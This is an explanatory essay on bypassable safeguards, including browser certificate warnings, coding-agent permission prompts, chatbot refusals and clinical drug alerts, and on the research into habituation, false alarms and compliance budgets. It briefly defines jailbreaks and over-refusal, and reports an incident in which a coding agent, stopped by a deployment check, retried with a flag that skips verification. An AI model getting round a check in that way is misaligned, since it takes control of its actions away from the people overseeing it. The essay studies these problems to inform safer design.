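# Bypassable safeguards and whether they teach people to ignore safety

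## What a bypassable safeguard is and how compliance is measured

A bypassable safeguard is a warning, prompt, refusal or other check that is meant to prevent a harmful action but that people can get past. Web browsers, hospital record systems, programming tools and AI chatbots all contain them. Makers have good reasons to allow bypassing, mainly that every check sometimes stops something harmless. But people who bypass these checks every day may over time start to ignore them, and may then ignore checks that matter more. Whether this happens is an empirical question, but it is harder to measure than it seems.

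The most familiar case is the browser warning. If a person opens a bank's website and the browser can't verify the site's certificate, the digital document that proves a website's identity, a warning fills the window instead of the page. *Improving SSL Warnings*, by Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, describes the version that Google shipped in Chrome 37 (SSL is the older name for the encryption behind secure web pages). A bright blue button leads back to safety, while the dark grey text link for continuing to the site appears only after the person clicks "Advanced".

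Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is a coding agent, a program in which an AI model edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* page, Manual mode uses permission prompts: the program stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, and waits for the developer to approve or deny each one. Manual mode was the usual starting point until August 2026, when Anthropic began replacing it as the default with a mode in which a second AI model reviews the actions (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Permission prompts remain common elsewhere. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Wang, Li and Tian found them in 15 of the 21 commercial and open-source agent systems they examined in April 2026.

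A user can bypass a chatbot's safeguard by typing an explanation instead of pressing a button. Suppose a nurse asks how much of a common painkiller would kill an adult, and the model declines. The nurse explains that the question concerns a patient, and the model answers. Someone pretending to be a nurse could type the same explanation.

Finally, there are flags, extra words on a command line that change how a program runs. A developer who is tired of approving commands can start Claude Code with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which turns off nearly all the prompts for the session. The first time, the developer has to accept responsibility in a dialog; the program saves the answer and skips the dialog in later sessions. A few checks remain, including one on commands that would delete the user's home directory. Anthropic has since added a setting, with "even more dangerously" in its name,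 that removes the prompt for those deletions too.

### Overrides and workarounds

An exit is any way past a safeguard. An override is an exit that the maker provides on purpose, such as the grey link, the approve button or the flag. A workaround is an exit that the maker did not intend, such as a second browser that does not show the warning, or a reworded request to a chatbot. Sometimes a model declines a harmless request, which researchers call over-refusal, and rewording the request can correct the mistake, as the nurse's explanation does. Rewording that makes the model do something its makers trained it to refuse is called a jailbreak.

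The difference matters because a maker can count, redesign or withdraw an override, but not a workaround it hasn't heard of. Some exits fall between the two. Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, contains a hidden keyword that takes a user past a full-page security warning. *Rotate the interstitial bypass keyword* (Lawrence, 2018) changed the keyword after two years because blogs and social media had made it better known. The keyword was an override for a developer testing a website, but close to a workaround for someone who learned it from a blog and typed it on an ordinary page.

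Overrides also differ in how much they allow. An approval can cover one command, or every later command of the same kind if the developer chooses not to be asked again, and the flag covers almost everything. Browsers differ in how long an exception lasts. *A Week to Remember*, by Weinberger and Felt, compared eight browsers in February 2016 and found that Edge dropped an exception when the browser restarted, Safari on the iPhone stored it permanently, and Firefox let the user choose. "Always allow" overrides tend to accumulate. Wang and colleagues note that each such click widens what an agent may do, while the tools offer no principled way to narrow it again.

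### Why makers ship exits

Safeguards are made bypassable mainly because of false alarms, in which something harmless sets off a warning, prompt or refusal. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) describe the rule that browser makers follow. The browser shows an error page that the user cannot bypass when an attack is certain, and a warning that the user can bypass when the alarm might be false. Most certificate errors might be false alarms. An attacker on the network can cause one, but so can a site owner who forgot to renew a certificate, and the two look much alike to a non-expert. Nobody knows the true attack rate, though Weinberger and Felt believe that false alarms far outnumber attacks. One browser in their comparison, UC Mini for Android, allowed no override, so its users could not reach misconfigured sites.

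A block without an override makes more sense where a false alarm is unlikely or a mistake would be very harmful. *HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS)* (Hodges, 2012) defines a web standard for such cases. The owner of a website can declare that browsers must connect to it only over a secure channel. After that, a certificate error ends the connection, with "no user recourse". The standard removes the option to click through because an attacker who intercepts traffic needs the victim to do so. The document also describes how the policy can lock visitors out of parts of a site that lack proper encryption, either because the owner applies it there or because an attacker manages to set it deliberately.

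Expert users are another reason to allow a bypass. A developer who runs a test server with a homemade certificate already knows why the warning appeared and doesn't learn anything from it. The same is true of someone who lets a coding agent run freely inside a disposable virtual machine, the kind of isolated setting for which Anthropic reserves its flag. Bypasses are also needed in emergencies. A doctor may need the record of an unconscious patient assigned to someone else, and many hospital systems let the doctor open it and log the access.

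Makers also allow bypasses because they fear losing users. This fear probably shapes more designs than they care to admit, since a product that interrupts too often invites people to try a rival. Users can also keep the product but turn off the safeguard. Anthropic reports that at one customer, the software company Gusto, tiresome permission prompts were pushing engineers toward switching off the checks altogether. Allowing limited bypasses can be safer if users would realistically disable the whole safeguard otherwise.

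### What the rates measure

In browser research, the click-through rate is the share of warnings that people proceed past, and adherence is the share after which they take the safer option. A browser warning has only these two outcomes, so adherence equals one minus the click-through rate. If people proceed past 50 of 200 warnings, the click-through rate is 25% and adherence is 75%.

Neither figure measures motive. Akhawe and Felt point out that a person who clicks through may have ignored the warning without reading or understanding it, or may have decided that it is a false alarm or that the computer is safe from the attack. The figures also depend on how the browser stores exceptions. Akhawe and Felt imagine a user who encounters two websites that trigger warnings, turns back from one, and visits the other nine times. The same behavior produces a click-through rate of 50% if the browser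 stores the exception (one click-through from two warnings) and 90% if it warns on every visit (nine from ten). The figures can also miss workarounds, because someone who closes the warning and opens the page in another browser looks like someone who heeded it.

The ideal click-through rate varies with the safeguard. Almost every malware warning in Chrome and Firefox was correct when Akhawe and Felt studied them, so the ideal rate was close to zero. They describe two views on false alarms about certificates. Some people want users to turn back even then, to pressure website owners to fix their certificates. Others want users to recognise the false alarm and proceed, which would make the ideal rate for those warnings 100%. Permission prompts usually concern actions that the developer wants, so the right answer is nearly always yes. For chatbot refusals, the closest measure of adherence is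 the share of refusals after which the user drops the request instead of rewording it. Researchers can measure this only with records that link one message to the next.

A high approval rate therefore does not by itself prove carelessness. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer, who approves every safe action and stops every dangerous one, still approves 99.9% of prompts. Here is the example for 100,000 prompts and four imaginary reviewers.

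| Reviewer | Safe prompts approved (of 99,900) | Dangerous prompts approved (of 100) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 99,900 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Approves everything unread | 99,900 | 100 | 100% |
| Denies 3% at random | 96,903 | 97 | 97.0% |
| Strict: stops all danger and 2,900 safe actions | 97,000 | 0 | 97.0% |

The random reviewer and the strict reviewer have the same approval rate, even though the random one approves 97 dangerous actions and the strict one approves none. If *p* is the share of prompts that are dangerous, *s* the approval rate on safe prompts and *d* the approval rate on dangerous ones, the overall rate is (1 − *p*)*s* + *pd*. When *p* is tiny, *d* barely affects the overall rate. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. That percentage cannot establish that many of them click by reflex, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do and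 may well be right.

Measuring compliance requires both *d* and *s*, because a reviewer who denies everything never misses a danger but also gets no work done. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) takes this approach, testing how an interface changes approvals of both unsafe and legitimate requests. In its experiment, 80 volunteers each used one of four interfaces to make 12 decisions about an agent's requests.

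Researchers can seldom calculate *d* from ordinary usage records. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a researcher needs about 100,000 prompts to collect 100 dangerous ones, enough to estimate the miss rate to within roughly ten percentage points either way. Someone also has to determine which prompts were dangerous. When Weinberger and Felt studied certificate warnings, they could not tell false alarms from attacks, so they instead used adherence and what they called the regret rate, which tracks how often people override a warning and later heed the same one. They concede that a change of behaviour is an imperfect sign of regret.

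A reviewer who approves a dangerous prompt has not necessarily been careless. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts show a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Some people also rely on safeguards other than the prompt. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed and surveyed practitioners. Some paid less attention to prompts because the agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated space that limits the damage it can do, and others inspected the finished changes. Usage data also suggest this pattern. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approve fewer steps one by one but interrupt the agent more often. However, several of the practitioners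 admitted to approval fatigue, which means checking less carefully because they had to approve many requests.

### Four claims about lasting harm

"Exits erode safety" bundles together four claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

The simplest is that people come to respond less to the same safeguard. This might happen through habituation, where repetition weakens the response to a stimulus, or because false alarms have given people good reason to doubt the safeguard. A test needs random assignment because people who see many warnings differ from people who see few. They may visit riskier sites, for instance. Weinberger and Felt had a suitable set-up when they randomly assigned Chrome users to six rules for storing exceptions, from a single browser session up to three months, which changed how often a repeat warning could appear. To measure attention, such a study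 should compare responses to warnings on sites where the person has no earlier exception. Otherwise, the arithmetic that separates 50% from 90% in the example above will look like a change in the user. To attribute the effect to the option to bypass the warning rather than to repetition, researchers would also need a group that sees the same warning equally often but cannot bypass it.

A second claim is that people miss the serious instance among the routine ones. The natural way to test this is to hide a dangerous request in a run of safe ones and vary the length of the run. Anthropic commissioned a version with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the research firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Planting only one prompt per session keeps danger rare, as it is in real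 work, whereas making every third prompt dangerous would put anyone on guard. However, each tester then supplies only one observation. The testers also worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work.

The habit might also spread to other safeguards. Psychologists call it generalization when habituation to one stimulus carries over to a similar one. Felt and colleagues feared something similar in browsers, because users confuse certificate warnings with malware and phishing warnings. The many false alarms from certificate warnings could therefore make users trust the other, more accurate warnings less. An experimenter can test for this spread by having one group dismiss a safeguard many times, then showing a different, unfamiliar safeguard to that group and to a second group that had no such practice. Varying the similarity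 between the two safeguards would show how much the spread depends on it. A survey that finds the same people ignoring both kinds of warning would not show that the habit spreads, because those people may simply be more willing to take risks.

The fourth claim is about tools and know-how, which can spread to other blocks and other people even when the people using them are paying full attention. Software can use workarounds too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a check stopped a deployment and the agent tried again with a flag that skips verification. To test this claim, researchers have to track the technique rather than the person. They could try a workaround for one block on a range of others, or count how often people use it before and after it is published. The Chromium keyword would have suited such a study, since each change of the word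 resets public knowledge to near zero. Lawrence's note records the publicity and the wish to prevent misuse, but gives no count of how often people used the old word.

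## Habituation: how people stop noticing a repeated warning

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. Biologists have found it in single-celled organisms, insects, fish, rats and people. It spares an animal the effort of reacting to every harmless sound or movement, but it also makes a repeated warning easier to miss.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains habituation with a theory from 1970. The first time a person sees a warning, the brain stores a rough model of it. Each time after that, it automatically compares the screen with the model. If they match, the brain responds less strongly, and the person relies on memory instead of looking closely. Each repetition makes the model more stable and the response weaker.

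If the warning doesn't appear for a while, the model fades and the response partly returns, which researchers call spontaneous recovery, but some of the habituation can persist. *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* quotes a standard list of features that includes effects lasting "hours, days or weeks". Changing the stimulus also brings the response back, because the new version doesn't fit the model. In the mathematical model of *Habituation as optimal filtering*, the response recovers more when the new stimulus differs more from the old one.

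Researchers tell habituation from fatigue by checking whether the response returns when the stimulus changes. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* describes an experiment in which rats worked to switch on a light at the front of a chamber. Over half an hour they responded less and less. The experimenters then moved the light to the rear, and the rats responded more than they had at baseline, which tired rats would not have done.

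Habituation is hard to tell from a considered decision, because a click doesn't show whether the person judged the warning to be a false alarm or never took it in. Vance and colleagues also distinguish habituation from habit, a learned action such as pressing "OK" because that has always worked. Habituation affects whether people notice the warning, while habit affects what they do next. A person can even stop looking at a warning and still heed it every time, if the automatic response happens to be the safe one.

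### Five days in a brain scanner

Vance and colleagues first measured attention directly. Fifteen people each lay in a functional MRI scanner for half an hour a day, at the same time on five consecutive days, and looked at pictures of software. The scanner tracked blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, while a camera counted fixations, the points where their eyes came to rest.

Each day, participants saw 20 warnings that always looked the same and 20 that changed, with every warning shown four times for three seconds each. The changing warnings, called polymorphic, gained a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. In earlier scans of 25 people, reported in *From Warning to Wallpaper*, Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2016) had found that these four variations held attention best within a single session. Participants also saw 20 new software images each day. Fatigue would reduce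 their response to the new images as well as the warnings, so comparing the two separated habituation from fatigue.

Activity in the brain's visual areas fell as the warnings repeated. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017), an earlier account of the same experiment, reports a sharp drop by the second showing. The average number of eye fixations also fell, from 9.1 on the first day to about 7.4 on the fifth.

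The eye-tracking results also give a rough idea of how much attention people recover overnight. Within a day, people made about 0.25 fewer fixations each time a warning was repeated, so they made about 0.76 fewer on the fourth showing than on the first. By the next morning they had regained about 0.37, or roughly half. The net loss was about 0.4 fixations a day, close to the fall in the daily averages. The brain scans showed clear recovery on the second, third and fourth days but none on the fifth.

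Changing the design slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Within a day, fixations on the changing warnings fell about a third more slowly than on the fixed ones. Neither the scans nor the eye-tracking data supported Vance and colleagues' prediction that responses to the changing warnings would also recover more overnight.

According to the 2017 account, habituation is an automatic response and not "willful carelessness". That is a reasonable reading of the attention data, but the participants only rated how severe each picture seemed and never had to heed or ignore a warning. Their attention fell even though they had nothing to bypass, so repetition is enough to cause habituation. People would probably also stop noticing a warning they couldn't bypass if they saw it as often. A bypass may still add to the repetition, because people who can get past a warning have a reason to return to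 the same page and see it again.

### Three weeks in an app store

The second experiment measured what people did on their own phones. Vance and colleagues built an Android app store and recruited 134 students, telling them the study was about how people rank apps. Every weekday for three weeks, the students had to choose, install and rank three of ten little-known apps. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested.

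Most of these were harmless, such as changing the wallpaper, but four were dangerous: charging purchases to the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time and selling browsing data. The researchers told the students not to install any app that asked for one of these four, and made them pass a quiz on the list. They also said that the store was independent, that they could not vouch for its apps and that students who reviewed too many dangerous ones might lose their course credit. In fact, the researchers controlled the store and had checked the apps.

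The analysis covers the 102 students who took part on at least seven days. They saw an average of 4.74 warnings a day, far fewer than the 260 images a day in the scanner. Of the 7,248 warnings, 2,695 listed a risky permission, and adherence means cancelling the installation after one of those. Among the 55 students whose warnings always looked the same, adherence fell from 87% to 55% over the three weeks. The other 47 saw a design that kept changing, with 16 variations that included flashing and spinning, and their adherence fell from 87% to 76%.

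Vance and colleagues fitted a statistical model to these choices. It works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that a person heeds a warning divided by the chance that they don't. For the fixed design, after *n* earlier warnings of any kind, the main part of the model is:

log-odds of adherence = 2.082 − 0.027*n*

Log-odds of *x* correspond to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)). At the start *n* is 0, so the log-odds are 2.082 and predicted adherence is 89%. A student who saw 4.74 warnings a day for 15 days saw about 71. The log-odds are then 2.082 − 1.917 = 0.165, and predicted adherence is 54%, close to the 55% the researchers observed.

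For the changing design, the model adds 0.015 to the slope, so each warning lowers the log-odds by only 0.012. It also adds 0.238 to the starting point, although that difference could easily be due to chance. Here are the predictions for both designs.

| Warnings seen so far | Fixed design | Changing design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 91% |
| 24 (about one week) | 81% | 88% |
| 47 (about two weeks) | 69% | 85% |
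| 71 (about three weeks) | 54% | 81% |

These figures do not account for recovery. If a risky warning came after a day or more away, the model adds 0.787 to the log-odds of adherence, enough to offset the effect of 29 earlier warnings. After 71 warnings, that raises predicted adherence for the fixed design from 54% to 72%. However, the estimate is uncertain, and it reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance only because the researchers used a one-sided test.

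The figures also don't show the large differences between individuals. The number of warnings, the design and the rest days together explain about 10% of the variation in the students' choices. Adding stable differences between students raises this to 35%. Evidently some students kept reading the permissions, while others never read them much.

The changing design still lost 11 percentage points in three weeks, and nobody knows where the decline would have stopped. *SoK* (2022), a review of phishing research, predicts that changing warnings will eventually lose their effect.

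### Did the students learn that nothing happens?

Vance and colleagues acknowledge that adherence may have fallen because the students learned that the warnings were false alarms, rather than because of habituation. No student who installed a risky app suffered for it. Ignoring warnings that seem to be false alarms can be sensible, and it calls for a different remedy from habituation.

They answer that both groups had the same harmless experience, yet the group that saw the changing design kept heeding most of the warnings. They add that the scanner experiment showed habituation directly.

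Adherence fell by 32 points in one group and 11 in the other, which is good evidence that harmless experience does not fully explain the decline. If it did, adherence should have fallen by about the same amount in both groups. The difference also rules out students' boredom with a three-week chore as a complete explanation, since both groups had the same chore.

It can't show how much of the 32-point fall was habituation. Students who noticed more of the warnings installed fewer risky apps, so they had fewer chances to learn that nothing happens. Students may also have taken a changed design for a different warning to which their earlier experience didn't apply, or thought a flashing one was more serious. In each case, part of the gap between the groups would come from what students believed about the warnings rather than whether they noticed them. The scanner experiment doesn't settle this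 either, because its participants never had to decide whether to heed a warning.

A survey after the three weeks also supports habituation. Participants rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6.0 out of 7 on average, against 2.0 for the safe ones. They still worried about an app having access to their credit card, though they may have decided that this particular store was harmless. Vance and colleagues conclude that habituation was a key factor and that others may have contributed, which seems right.

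### Dialogs that force people to read

In the fixed design, only the list of permissions changed from app to app. Students who recognised the box could easily miss the one line that mattered. Another remedy is to keep the box the same and make people look at that line.

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested several ways of getting users to notice the key text in a warning. In the swipe design, users had to move the mouse across the text before the risky button would work. In the typing design, they had to retype it. Other designs delayed the button or revealed the text gradually. All of them slowed only the risky choice, and users could cancel at any time.

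The researchers first tried the designs on people who had never seen them. They paid online workers to review games, one of which seemed to need a new version of Microsoft's Silverlight plugin. The installation dialog named the publisher as "Microsoft" for some workers and "Miicr0s0ft" for others. With an ordinary dialog, 63% installed the genuine version and 61% the suspicious one, so the publisher's name made almost no difference. When people had to retype the name, 60% installed the genuine version and 32% the suspicious one. Highlighting the name in yellow on black also worked fairly well, with 65% installing the genuine version and 39% the suspicious one.

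Highlighting failed once people were used to it. In a separate experiment, workers had five minutes to answer "yes" to as many identical dialogs as they could, while a line of text in the dialog showed their progress. After two and a half minutes, that text was replaced by an instruction to press "no" to finish early. The first time the instruction appeared, only 14% of people with the ordinary dialog and 15% of those with the highlighted one followed it. The share ranged from 43% to 73% for designs that delayed people or made them act, and was highest for the design that made them type. A design can therefore look much better when tested on people who have never seen the warning than it will be after a month of use.

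Forcing attention takes time. People needed a median of 37 seconds to get through their first swipe dialog. With practice they took under five seconds, but the swipe still added three or four seconds each time. *SoK* describes a similar trade-off in email, where making people wait a few seconds before they could click a link reduced the number who fell for phishing but slowed down everyone's work. A delay of a few seconds matters little for a rare warning, but it adds up when a prompt appears a hundred times a day.

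Everyone in the 2013 test had seen many dialogs before the text changed, so the test could not measure how much repetition had reduced their attention. In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014) added groups that saw only a few. With the ordinary dialog, the share of people who responded to the change fell to a third between the least repetition and the most. With the two designs that made people interact with the text, the share did not fall, and the researchers described those designs as apparently resilient to habituation.

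### What happened when others repeated the test

In *Replication*, Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) repeated the 2014 experiment with the original software, comparing the ordinary dialog with the swipe design. The table shows the share of people who pressed "no" the first time they were told to, calculated from the counts *Replication* gives for both studies. Each figure is based on 87 to 114 people.

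| Dialogs seen before the change | Ordinary, 2014 | Ordinary, 2019 | Swipe, 2014 | Swipe, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

The swipe design beat the ordinary dialog at every level in both studies, but its apparent immunity to habituation did not hold up. In 2019 the share fell by 18 points between one dialog and 20, more than chance would usually produce in groups of this size.

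In the top row, 72% of people with the ordinary dialog in 2019 missed the change after seeing just one earlier dialog. Habituation during the experiment can hardly explain this. Some people were presumably hurrying, since the task rewarded speed, and others may already have been used to dismissing pop-ups after years of doing so. Busse and colleagues suggest that the pool of online workers had changed since the original study, perhaps because workers had become more experienced with such experiments.

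Busse and colleagues then tested whether people make fewer mistakes when they have money to lose, which bears on the alternative explanation for the app-store results. In a new experiment with 1,236 people, each dialog showed who had signed a message. Some participants earned 2.5 or 10 cents for every properly signed message they opened, up to 50 cents, and lost the whole bonus if they opened one signed by "Unknown". (The researchers offered everyone the full bonus afterwards.) The share of wrong choices was 12 to 14 percentage points lower among these participants than among those with no bonus. People pay more attention when a mistake costs them money, so inattention to warnings is not entirely automatic.

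With the ordinary dialog, seeing 20 dialogs beforehand instead of one raised the share of wrong choices by 16 percentage points. The swipe design cancelled almost all of that increase, so the evidence on whether it resists habituation is mixed. In the best-fitting statistical model, the threat of losing money reduced mistakes by about the same amount however many dialogs people had seen, which modestly supports Vance and colleagues. If people stopped heeding warnings mainly because ignoring them had no consequences, the threat should have made repetition less harmful. However, dangerous messages were also much rarer for the people who saw 20 dialogs, so the 16-point increase may partly reflect rarity rather than repetition.

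Few researchers have checked results like these. In *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy*, Mack, Berens and colleagues (2026) searched 13 publication venues for replications of user studies from 2016 to 2025. They found 24, none of which copied the original exactly. The only one about habituation to warnings was the study by Busse and colleagues. None of the 24 repeated the app-store experiment, so the evidence for the fall from 87% to 55% still comes from 55 students at one university.

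## False alarms and effort: when bypassing is a reasoned choice

Some people read a warning, understand it and bypass it anyway, because they think heeding it would waste their time. They may be right. A simple rule from decision theory gives the conditions under which complying pays:

probability of danger, given the warning × loss avoided > cost of complying

The loss avoided is the harm that complying would prevent. The cost includes time, effort and whatever the person gives up by turning back.

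The probability that a warning is correct is often much lower than people expect, because even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose that 1 case in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a detector catches 99% of dangers but also gives a false alarm in 1% of safe cases. In a million cases, it gives 99 correct warnings for the 100 dangerous cases and 9,999 false alarms for the 999,900 safe ones, so just under 1% of its warnings are correct. Complying is then worthwhile only if the loss it would prevent is more than about 102 times the effort it takes. If turning back takes ten minutes, the danger would have to cause a loss of more than 17 hours.

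Here is how that multiple changes with the detector and the danger.

| Dangerous cases | Dangers detected | False alarms in safe cases | Warnings that are correct | Loss needed, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 1% | 1.0% | 102 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 1% | 1.0% | 101 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 0.1% | 9.0% | 11 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 0.01% | 49.8% | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 1% | 9.0% | 11 |

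Cutting false alarms by 90% makes each warning about nine times as likely to be correct, while catching every danger barely changes that likelihood.

People can also check a warning before deciding whether to bypass it. Suppose ignoring a real danger would lose someone ten hours, and turning back takes ten minutes. With the first detector in the table, turning back saves an average of 5.9 minutes per warning, less than the ten it takes. But someone who could reliably spot a false alarm in less than about 5.8 minutes should still check, because they would then turn back only when the danger is real. A low probability of danger can therefore justify bypassing nearly every warning, but it justifies bypassing them unread only if checking takes too long or the person couldn't tell a false alarm from a real one.

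The rule also leaves out losses to other people. If an employer, a patient or a coworker would bear the loss, bypassing a warning can be sensible for the person who does it but bad for everyone else.

### Learning from false alarms

Users don't know how likely danger is, so they estimate it from experience. If a warning has been wrong many times, they trust it less even when they still notice it. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.

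Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for learning from experience, shows how quickly trust in a warning could fall. A person who starts with no idea how accurate a warning is, and then sees *n* false alarms and no real danger, should estimate a 1/(*n* + 2) chance that the next warning is correct. That is 10% after eight false alarms and 1% after 98.

Even a sensible learner can go wrong when danger is rare. If 1% of warnings are correct, about 61% of people who see 50 of them will never meet a real danger, so they can't learn from experience that the warning is ever right. Feedback is also often poor. Someone who turns back from a website doesn't find out whether the danger was real, and someone who goes ahead may pick up malicious software without noticing.

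Tornado warnings are a better test, because people soon learn whether a tornado came. About three quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared areas with different shares of false alarms, using a statistical model of tornado deaths and injuries between 1986 and 2004. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of false alarms, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. The result held when they defined the areas and time periods differently.

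These effects are large, and the outcome matters more than any survey answer. Forecasters could catch more tornadoes by warning more readily, but they would also raise more false alarms. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and the length of advance notice affect casualties by about the same amount, which suggests that warning more readily wouldn't save lives. However, the study wasn't a randomized experiment, so areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways the model didn't include. The data also cover casualties rather than how many people ignored a warning.

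Survey evidence is less clear. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) compared survey answers from 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States with their counties' false alarm records. A county's actual share of false alarms predicted neither what residents believed about false alarms nor whether they took protective action. Residents who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to protect themselves. Other survey research also finds that people's beliefs don't match the local record, but it finds that the record does predict how they respond. People also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. Some may not count a warning as false if the tornado touched down in the next town.

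If people respond less in places with more false alarms but don't believe false alarms are more common there, they can't simply be reacting to the number they remember. Given the casualty data, false alarms probably have some effect, but the surveys don't make clear why. Individual disasters can't settle the question, though they have persuaded some forecasters. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, almost 80% of warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false before the deadly 2011 season, and the meteorologist James Spann has "no doubt" that false alarms killed people that year.

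### Doctors and drug alerts

Doctors get far more warnings than residents of Alabama do. When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, the system may warn of an allergy, an interaction with another drug or a dose too high for the patient's kidneys. The doctor can usually override the alert, sometimes after choosing a reason from a list.

Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, examined about 157,000 medication alerts. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 53% of them. Reviewers judged a sample of the overrides and found about half appropriate. The share was 92% for allergy alerts but only 12% for alerts about kidney function, though prescribers overrode more than three quarters of both.

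In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed more than three years of records from 112 primary care clinicians to find out why clinicians ignore alerts. Some alerts were reminders about recommended care, and clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one with each additional reminder in a visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

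The researchers also tested for habituation directly. If clinicians had been getting used to the alerts, their acceptance of a new reminder should have fallen over time, but it didn't. This fits better with clinicians ignoring reminders that tell them nothing new than with clinicians no longer noticing them. But the study was observational, and a patient who triggers six reminders is probably sicker than one who triggers only one, which leaves the clinician less time for each reminder.

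### Herley's argument

In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Microsoft researcher Herley (2009) applied the cost-benefit rule to security advice in general. He argued that people reject such advice because following it takes more effort than the protection is worth, though experts often describe them as lazy or ignorant.

If an attack causes harm *H* to a share *p* of users each year, and a piece of advice reduces that share by Δ*p*, following the advice saves the average user Δ*p* × *H* a year. The burden of following it should be smaller than that. Herley gives the example of an attack that hits 1% of users a year and takes each victim ten hours to clean up. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, or just under one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow wastes more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly.

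The effort of avoiding an attack can also outweigh the benefit when the threat is real. Herley estimated that phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords, caused $60 million in losses a year in the United States. Divided among 180 million adults online, that came to 33 cents each, less than three minutes' pay at the minimum wage. Herley calculated that if they all spent a minute a day checking web addresses for fakes, the time would be worth $15.9 billion a year, about 265 times the losses it could prevent. Many users wouldn't have saved even the 33 cents, because banks usually refunded stolen money.

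Herley thinks experts and users disagree because experts describe the worst case, while users experience the average one. About 0.37% of users fell for phishing each year, so the harm to a victim was about 270 times the average across all users. Certificate warnings were an extreme case, since Herley could find no evidence that one had ever protected a user.

The argument is strong against daily chores that everyone must do to prevent a rare, modest loss, but weaker against a warning that appears only when something looks wrong and takes a few seconds to read. Average losses also don't reflect the stakes for people with much more to lose, such as an employee whose password opens a company's payroll system. And an infected computer can send spam or attack other machines, but its owner has little reason to take that harm into account.

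Herley also assumes that users weigh the trade-off, which the arithmetic can't prove. It shows that users often lose less by ignoring advice than by following it, but someone who clicks through by habit would save just as much time as someone who had weighed the trade-off. The experiment by Busse and colleagues gives better evidence because it varied the stakes. People made fewer mistakes when they stood to lose a bonus, so at least some of them were adjusting their effort to what was at risk.

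The advice can still be useful. Herley accepts that strong passwords are better than weak ones, but objects that advisers disregard the time users spend following their advice. Advisers can keep adding tasks that are each worthwhile until the total is more than anyone can manage. Herley cites a US government list of 51 tips, each leading to at least a page of text.

### The compliance budget

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham had already built a theory around this limit in *The Compliance Budget* (2008). They interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. Employees weighed the burden of following a rule against what they would gain from it. The researchers concluded that compliance declines once people have put in a certain amount of effort, which they called the compliance budget.

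An employee might spend the morning replacing an expired password and waiting for a security update. A colleague then asks for a file, which company rules require sending on an encrypted memory stick. Encrypting the stick may be the easiest and most useful task of the day, but the employee has had enough and sends the file from a personal email account.

Later interviews suggest that employees break security rules mainly when the rules interfere with their work. *Comply or die is dead* analyses the reasons 126 employees gave for breaking security policies and identifies a perceived conflict with productive work. Employees may prefer this explanation to admitting carelessness.

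Interviews also can't show that a fixed budget exists. Nobody has a unit for it, and a manager can explain any drop in compliance by saying the budget ran out. A better test would excuse a random half of a company's employees from an unrelated security chore. If the budget theory is right, those employees should comply more with the remaining rules than the rest do.

Habituation doesn't predict this. The table shows what each explanation, taken alone, predicts for compliance after four changes.

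| Change | Habituation | Costs and benefits | Compliance budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warning gets a new look | Rises | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Complying takes less time | Stays the same | Rises | Rises |
| As many warnings, but more are correct | Stays the same | Rises as people learn | Rises as people learn |
| The employer drops an unrelated rule | Stays the same | Stays the same | Rises |

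All three explanations can be true of the same person. Researchers can't distinguish between them by testing the usual remedy, showing fewer false alarms, because it should help if any of them is true.

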